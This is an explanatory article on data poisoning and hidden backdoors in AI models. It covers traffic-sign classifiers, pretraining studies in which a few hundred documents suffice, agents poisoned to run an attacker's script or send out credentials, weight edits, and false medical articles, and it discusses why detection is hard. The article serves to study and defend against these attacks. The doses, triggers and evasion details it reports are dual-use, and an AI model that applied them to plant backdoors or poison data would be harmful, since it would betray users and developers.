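# Data poisoning and hidden backdoors in AI models, software and chips, and why they are hard to detect

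## What a backdoor is and what it means to detect one

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a computer system that stays inactive until a condition chosen by an attacker, called the trigger, occurs. What the backdoor does once active is called the payload. The system can be a program, a chip or an AI model, and the attacker can be anyone who contributed to making it, including a stranger whose web page ended up in a model's training data. Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor in a model. The attacker adds or alters some of the data the model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Backdoor poisoning of neural networks,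 the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, followed in 2017.

Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software as instructions that other people can read. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so there are no such instructions to check. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), argues that this may make poisoning harder to deal with than a malicious change to code. Security tools can flag altered code, but the effect of poisoned data is somewhere in what the model has learned.

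### How a model learns

A neural network is a long calculation. To label an image, it takes the image as a list of numbers and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The last layer gives a probability for each possible label. The model learns its weights in training, and they determine its behaviour.

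Training needs a set of examples with the right answers attached, and a loss function, which scores how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The training algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, it looks for the weights Θ that minimise the sum

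Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ its label, F_Θ the network and L the loss. A planted example enters this sum on the same terms as an honest one, so whoever can add examples has some influence on the weights. Developers then measure accuracy on a validation set, which consists of examples they kept out of training.

Language models learn in much the same way, except that the right answer at each point is the next word or word fragment of a text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage and uses text gathered mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training covers the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that can run commands and operate other software). It typically includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and fine-tuning on example dialogues.

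Later training on clean data does not necessarily undo earlier poisoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) that researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of several small language models, then gave them entirely clean post-training. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, had an attack success rate of 92.7%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, so it depends a good deal on what counts as a test. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. If each answer independently had about an 8% chance of containing the command, that would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure.

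### The road-sign experiment

Gu and his co-authors, at New York University, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one ready-made. A dishonest trainer could attach a second network that detects a trigger and overrides the first, but the user specifies the network's structure and would notice the extra parts. The experiment therefore tested whether one ordinary network could learn to do both jobs.

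The researchers took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the images and pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, then trained a standard network on the original and altered images together, once for each of the three pictures.

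| Network | Average accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoored networks would pass a normal acceptance check of average accuracy, because a validation set of ordinary photographs contains no trigger. However, the network with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate than a clean network on ordinary speed-limit signs, a larger gap than the averages suggest. A user with a clean network for comparison might well have asked why, but a user who outsources the training usually doesn't have one.

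The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored US network on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might after downloading it. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. A network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the same sticker appeared, so most of the drop came from the backdoor. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, though its effect was much weaker than in the original network. It survived partly because three groups of neurons in a late layer responded only when the trigger was present, and the retraining had left that layer unchanged.

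### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Some poisoning only makes a model less accurate. In 2008 researchers trained a spam filter on spam full of words from legitimate emails, and it then blocked more legitimate mail. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in the accuracy figures developers already monitor.

Other poisoning shifts a model's behaviour everywhere, for example by slanting its answers on politics. Banerjee and Aarne consider such bias relatively easy to find, because an evaluator can ask many questions on sensitive topics and the slant will keep appearing. People may still disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, is an extreme case. Users poisoned it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down.

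A triggered backdoor escapes both kinds of check because the model's general quality stays high and the bad behaviour is absent from nearly every test. Targeted poisoning is a borderline case, in which the attacker corrupts the model's answers on a few particular inputs and so doesn't need to add a trigger later. An evaluator who never tries those inputs won't see the corrupted answers, just as one who never tries the trigger won't see the backdoor's behaviour.

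### Where the attacker stands

An outsider can supply poisoned data without any access to the developer. Publishing text where a web crawler will collect it may be enough. But the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or what effect it has, and Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who can also study the filters beforehand.

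Someone who runs the training has far more freedom. The dishonest trainer in the road-sign scenario can add data, change the learning algorithm's settings or set weights by hand, and the user sees only the result. Researchers often call this poisoning too, so *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term "model poisoning" for when the attacker controls the training procedure, and keeps "data poisoning" for when the attacker can only alter the data.

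An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model, either from inside the company or by uploading an altered copy to a public library. Banerjee and Aarne gave this route low priority because, they argued, it leaves clear traces, such as weights set to zero or a sudden jump in the loss. Crude tampering does leave such traces, but more recent work makes their assessment look optimistic. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a model with 8 billion weights, choosing neurons that did almost nothing on normal inputs. The payload, a command for an agent to run, appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. On a larger model the success rate was between 51% and 84%, depending on how many examples the researchers used to tune the edit. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited models that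 process images and text, altering less than 0.03% of the weights at a cost of under $30 per attack.

Finally, the attacker may control the underlying software or chip. Training relies on code libraries and random number generators that the developer usually did not write, and every program runs on a processor that somebody else designed and manufactured. These people, tools and components make up the product's supply chain. A malicious change to a chip's circuitry, known as a hardware Trojan, can do harm even when nobody has tampered with the data or the weights.

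### Four tasks under one name

Researchers use "detection" for several different achievements, and success at one of them may be of little help with the others.

The most basic form of detection is noticing that a backdoor exists. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that reads a model's weights without a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. The detector's usefulness depends on how common tampering is. If one model in a thousand on a public library were backdoored, it would raise about 97 false alarms for each backdoored model. Its results could help decide which models to inspect more closely, but could hardly establish that a particular model has a backdoor.

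To find the trigger, some methods for image classifiers search for a small pattern that reliably forces a wrong label, though they generally assume that the pattern is fixed. Searching for triggers is harder in language models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) attributes this partly to the enormous number of possible phrases, which a search cannot adjust gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. A search can also turn up ordinary words that influence the output without being triggers. For example, "awful" pushes a model towards calling a review negative even if no attacker has tampered with the model.

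A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, by altering the model's weights or suppressing suspicious outputs. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the effectiveness of these methods varies across models and attacks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses another option, adding random noise to every input to disrupt a trigger that consists of a small, precise change. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it. A defender who never learns the trigger also cannot directly confirm that the removal worked.

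To identify poisoned data, the developer searches the training set for examples that stand out. This is easier when the poison is a fairly large share of the data. Deleting the examples doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so the developer still has to retrain or repair it. If the attacker edited the model's weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to find.

### Why random testing fails

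Goldwasser and her co-authors describe a bank that pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But the company has built the model so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the loan amount, always produces an approval. The bank's tests will miss this if applications with that change are rare enough among the ones it set aside.

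The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the trigger occurs in a fraction p of test inputs and that the tests are random and independent. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that N tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If each test has a one-in-a-billion chance (p) of triggering the backdoor, the chance that a million tests all miss it is (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. The tester would need about 693 million tests for an even chance of triggering it at least once.

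The value of p can be far smaller than one in a billion. If the trigger is a random string of 128 bits, p is 1/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and a million tests have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³³ of finding it. A machine running a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would have a chance of roughly one in a trillion. For the road-sign networks, p was zero in the ordinary validation set, and testing more photographs from the same source would not have triggered the backdoor.

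The formula assumes that the tester recognises the payload on seeing it, which is optimistic if the payload is a subtle bug in code. But it covers only blind testing, and testers can improve their odds by guessing likely triggers, such as dates or company names. Attackers also do not always want a rare trigger, since somebody has to get it into the model's input. Testers with white-box access, who can read the weights, code or circuit, have more information than those with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

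### What "undetectable" means

White-box access also has limits, and stating them requires a more exact definition of detection. The definition uses a test in which a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The tester examines the model and guesses which kind it is. Because training involves random choices, honest training could produce many different models, so the tester has no single honest model to compare it with.

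A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than guessing. A test that succeeds may exist, but it would take too long to run. Proofs of this property assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Some of these proofs involve backdoors with cryptographic triggers.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test, however much computing power it uses, can tell backdoored models from honest ones with more than a stated small advantage over guessing. This advantage depends on the total variation distance δ between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, which ranges from 0 to 1. The best possible tester is right with probability ½ + δ/2, or 51% of the time when δ = 0.02. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that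 such backdoors exist for a large class of networks, even when the tester can read every weight.

Experimental papers tend to use the word more loosely. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that without a formal definition, attackers and defenders can keep overtaking each other indefinitely. For example, ordinary tests did not reveal the seven edited neurons, but a program that read the weights caught most edits of that type.

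## A few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining

Anyone can publish a web page, so pretraining is a stranger's best chance to poison a language model. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the data. The amount of text in that share grows with the dataset. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer because they train on more data.

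In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to poison every model the team tried, however much clean text it was trained on.

### The 72 models

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained each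 setup with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. An attacker might use this to stop models from working on particular web pages, but the researchers chose it mainly because they could test for it right after pretraining. Some other backdoors, such as those that put flaws into computer code, show up reliably only after further training.

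They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely options. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly deteriorated by that point.

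With 250 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training was over 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed in all of them. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the two largest models showed no effect until they had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then deteriorated quickly. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, and in the runs with 250 documents its final rise was only about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. The number of documents needed was therefore only roughly constant across model sizes, and the attack worked better on larger models.

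The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

which is about as much text as three or four novels. As a share of the largest model's data it was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. That share was more than 20 times the larger model's, yet both models acquired the backdoor. An attacker following the 0.1% rule would have prepared about 155,000 documents of this length for the larger model.

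### Why the number can matter more than the share

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns what should follow the trigger almost entirely from the poisoned documents, no matter how large the rest of the dataset is.

A toy calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that one weight, w, affects the output only when the trigger is present. It starts at 0, and the backdoor is complete when it reaches 1. If each poisoned document moves w by a fraction η of the remaining distance, then after N poisoned documents

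w = 1 − (1 − η)ᴺ

The formula does not include the number of clean documents because they never change w. With η = 0.01, w is 0.63 after 100 poisoned documents and 0.92 after 250. In real networks, however, clean text changes weights that the backdoor also uses and can gradually weaken it. The models in the experiment also changed far more suddenly than w does in the formula.

The reasoning also depends on the trigger being rare. An attacker who wants to change a model's answers on a popular subject has to compete with all the unpoisoned text about it. A later section describes an attack whose strength depends on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned samples.

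Souly and colleagues tested in several other settings whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. The team also poisoned Pythia early, halfway and near the end of its original training. Each time, the backdoor took hold after about four batches of poisoned text (a batch is the group of examples that the algorithm processes before it changes the weights), so the clean text already used in training made little difference.

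Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the success rate. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the language-switching backdoor past 80% success, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. A formula the researchers fitted to the Llama results implies that 100 times as much data would raise the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34. They caution that slightly different data could have produced another formula.

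All of this supports the claim that the number matters most. It does not test the explanation, which would mean putting the trigger into varying numbers of clean documents, with normal text after it, and seeing whether the backdoor weakens. The researchers did not run that experiment, and some of their results are more complicated than the explanation suggests:

- The number depended on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting and 90 at the lowest. This fits the toy formula, in which a larger η means a smaller N.
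- Poisoned examples were less effective when many of them shared a batch. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.
- In one fine-tuning experiment, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end. The clean training in between had somehow made the model harder to poison, and the team had no good explanation.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight agent 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The trigger was a date, and the payload was an extra command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. They counted the backdoor as installed if its success rate reached 90%. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near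 this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

The clean examples did matter for teaching the model when to leave the payload out. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload in at most 2% of ordinary tests. When they did, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that rate, and a tester could have caught the rest without knowing the trigger. An attacker has to watch this balance when fine-tuning a model but not when poisoning pretraining data, where clean text will always vastly outnumber the poison.

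### An agent that runs the attacker's command

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues used a fairly harmless payload, gibberish, and ended before post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), the source of the 92.7% success rate in the previous section, addressed both limitations.

The researchers used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models, to train versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This post-training used no poisoned data. It consisted of fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of commands, general tasks and safe answers, then training on pairs of answers to prefer the safer one, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads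 a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time by replacing the script.

One type of trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to add anything after the model's release.

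The table shows results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text.

| Weights | Trigger | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
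| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Under pass@32, the measure from the previous section, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the command. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that contain it. Hu and colleagues prefer pass@32 because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, but pass@1 is a better guide to what will happen on any one occasion. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's pass@1 averaged 50.9%. About 8% could have been enough to produce the 92.7% pass@32 figure, so this backdoor was much more dependable than that figure alone would establish.

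The two measures also show that the backdoor worked unevenly across prompts. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command in 1.8% of attempts. If those successes had been spread randomly across prompts, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so some prompts must have set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never did. A tester who suspects a trigger would therefore learn more from trying it in many different prompts than from repeating it in one.

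The file-path trigger worked just as well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. This makes the trigger more useful to an attacker, but it could also help a tester, who would need to guess only the company's name, not an exact path.

The wording of the poisoned documents greatly affected the attack's success rate. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent meets the trigger and responds with the command, while others were ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time using the technical texts, but only 3.2% using the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for, though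 they did not test this directly. If they are right, poisoned data will be harder to filter out, because the more effective documents are also the ones that look normal.

### Smaller doses

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison in the largest model's training data, using the rare-string trigger. They had the resources for only one run at each amount.

| Share of training text | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
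|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest rate, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, though here they were spread over 2,500 short documents instead of 250 long ones. But the agent produced the command in only about 7 of every 10,000 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. The attack worked slightly more often than it did with 20 times as much poison, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the difference between the last two rows.

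Five further runs, covering all three model sizes, used 250 of these shorter documents, or about 50,000 tokens. None of the resulting models produced the command after post-training. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave a Pass@32 of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These are single runs with different amounts of clean text, so they don't rule out that this payload needs a near-constant number of documents across model sizes. However, the five runs with 250 documents show that this figure does not carry over to this payload.

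One likely reason is that the agent had to reproduce a particular command and the right address, whereas writing nonsense requires no precision. Anthropic had already warned that the 2025 result might not extend to more complex behaviour, and noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command. It is still unknown whether poisoned pretraining text could teach an agent to write a different, subtle flaw into each program it edits.

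### When further training removes a backdoor

In the agent experiment, clean post-training made the backdoor work more often instead of removing it. Directly after pretraining, the largest model's Pass@32 with the file-path trigger averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs. The first stage of fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and the two later stages left it about there. This is probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Once clean training had taught it to act as an agent, it could also act on the poison. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have underestimated the problem.

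Souly and colleagues got more encouraging results, although they tested different backdoors. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the success rate fell to almost zero.

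They also trained against the payload, which in this case was answering in German, by fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. A defender could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would have to know or guess what the backdoor does.

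Normal safety training may do something similar by accident. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang's team found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Developers train their models extensively to refuse harmful requests, but have no particular reason to train them against writing nonsense after a rare phrase. Safety training also doesn't usually cover the agent's payload, because downloading and running a script is a normal way to install software.

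That can't be the whole explanation, because the 100,000 clean examples that erased Llama's backdoor contained no harmful requests. Llama had learned its backdoor during fine-tuning, from a few hundred examples at most, whereas the agents' pretraining data included about 100 million tokens of poison. The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference determines whether a backdoor survives.

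### Why average quality barely moves

A general drop in performance could still reveal poisoning, but Hu and colleagues found no sign of one. Their poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Souly and colleagues gave eight tests to a backdoored Pythia model, which scored within 0.6 percentage points of the clean model on seven of them and 1 point lower on the eighth.

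Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect small effects from small doses. They studied how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of its training data is poisoned. In the simplest case, a model has one weight w, the clean data favour w = 0 and the poison favours w = 1. If the penalty is the squared distance from the favoured value, training minimises

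(1 − ε)w² + ε(w − 1)²

The training loss is lowest at w = ε, where the loss on clean data is ε². The weight moves in proportion to the amount of poison, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move barely raises it. With a tenth of the poison, the clean loss rises by a hundredth as much.

The general result has the same form. Let θ₀ be the best weights for clean data, g the difference at θ₀ between the slopes of the poisoned and the clean loss, H the curvature of the clean training loss, and G the curvature of the loss on clean test data. If all these functions are smooth, the clean loss curves upwards in every direction and θ₀ is also the best point for the test data, then the weights move by about −εH⁻¹g and the damage is approximately

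(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Real models did not follow this rule exactly. Halder and colleagues trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on clean and poisoned text, and found that the damage grew roughly as εᵃ. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. Early in training a was close to 1, so halving the poison roughly halved the damage. It then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

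They suggest this happens because a network has many directions in which the loss on clean data is almost flat, and training stops before the weights have settled in them. They worked out the consequences in a much simpler model, a regression on data with many extreme values, where a parameter q describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. When there is ample clean data for each quantity the model has to learn, the damage grows as ε to the power 2 − 2/q. When clean data is scarce relative to the number of quantities, the power is q/(q + 2). For q = 2 these powers are 1 and ½, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. The results differ because ample clean data dilutes the poison everywhere, while scarce data leaves places where almost nothing outweighs a single poisoned example. Extending these results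 to real language models requires assumptions that the researchers say they have not established.

The theory concerns general degradation, not backdoors. The poisoned text in the experiments contained a trigger, but Halder and colleagues reported the damage only on clean text and did not measure whether the trigger worked. They also used larger shares of poison than most backdoor studies, so the exponents they measured may not hold at a share of 0.00016%.

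The quadratic rule still helps explain how a backdoor can be strong while the average over clean text hardly changes. The rule requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction, and a weight that acts only when the trigger is present breaks that condition. The weight's value has no effect on clean text, so poisoned documents can push it to 1 without worsening the clean score. Averages over clean text will therefore reflect the poison's side effects, which may be tiny, but not the backdoor itself.

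### What the attacker still needs

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and leading commercial models are much larger. The available trends suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. Attack success rose with model size in every version of the agent experiment, and Dillon Bowen and colleagues concluded in a 2024 study of poisoned fine-tuning that larger models were more susceptible. But the agent results cover only a sevenfold range of sizes, and Anthropic considers it unclear how long the number of poisoned documents needed will stay nearly constant as models grow.

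The attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Both pretraining studies skipped this step by placing the poison directly in the dataset, after any filtering. Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Filtering would force an attacker to publish more documents. If a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset has to publish about 2,500, and if it removes 99%, about 25,000. Random tokens should be fairly easy to filter, because they look nothing like normal writing. The technical texts in the agent experiment would be harder to filter, although on present evidence an attacker would need far more than 250 of them.

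## False medical articles and the ways planted text reaches training sets

False articles can change a model's answers without any trigger. A model that has learned a false claim about vaccines may repeat it to anyone who asks about them. In January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing 0.001% of the training text with false articles produced this effect, and that standard medical tests of the models did not detect it.

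### The vaccine experiment

Alber's team altered The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which come up more than 14 million times in The Pile, according to the technology site TechSpot. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false articles within 24 hours.

At first the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text about one of the three fields. The models gave more false answers about the targeted topics, and also more harmful answers about other medical subjects. The team then tried smaller amounts. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the result for the smallest, in which vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion tokens and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed cost $5 to generate.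 By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight, 100 billion tokens would suit a model with about 5 billion weights, far smaller than a leading commercial one.

The team measured harm through what *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes as blinded clinical review, in which the reviewers don't know whether a passage came from a poisoned model. The rise in harm was only just statistically significant. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one in 26 experiments. He also notes that the team used only one training dataset.

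The size of the effect is also unclear. A model that gave harmful answers 10% of the time would now do so about 10.5% of the time if 4.8% is a relative increase, or 14.8% of the time if it means percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but that figure doesn't show which reading is correct without the clean model's rate.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the text must stay at 0.001%, whereas the backdoor experiments needed a near-constant number of documents. This assumption is a reasonable guess because vaccines, unlike a rare trigger, are a common subject in clean text.

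### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A likely reason is that benchmarks cover a wide field and report an average. If 5 of 1,000 questions are about vaccines and poisoning makes the model get all 5 wrong, its score falls by only half a percentage point. Multiple-choice questions also don't show what the model would write when a patient asks for advice.

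Other experiments found the same pattern. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained existing language models further on plausible false claims. At poisoning ratios of 50% and above, more than 55% of the answers about the targeted facts flipped from true to false, while overall performance held up. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities, such as Berlin for France, and compared them with models that had seen the same number of true statements. On 14,042 general questions, the model trained on false statements scored only 0.31 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

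Asking directly about the affected fact is a better test, if the tester knows which fact to ask about, but it can still mislead. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which a program with a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. After heavy poisoning, eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct questions, but the program's false picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. At half that dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, so a tester relying on direct questions would have cleared those cases. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct pick changed to the false capital.

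### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer as the model produces it. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the claims about them against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the program caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful passages, it would miss about 8 and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones. Harmful answers are presumably rarer in normal use than in this test, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

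NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, says the program runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware and works with any model. But the program can only be as good as the graph, and it can't confirm findings too recent to be in the graph. Its warnings also don't show whether an error came from poisoning or from a model's ordinary tendency to make things up.

Checking relationships does have an advantage over searching for a known false detail, because a model's output can include a false claim without that detail. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Of the models' 36 answers, 15 included the claim of arson arrests, but only 7 of those gave the number 183. A search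 for that number would have missed the other 8.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Alber's team put their articles directly into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two reliable ways for an outsider to plant text or images in a training set.

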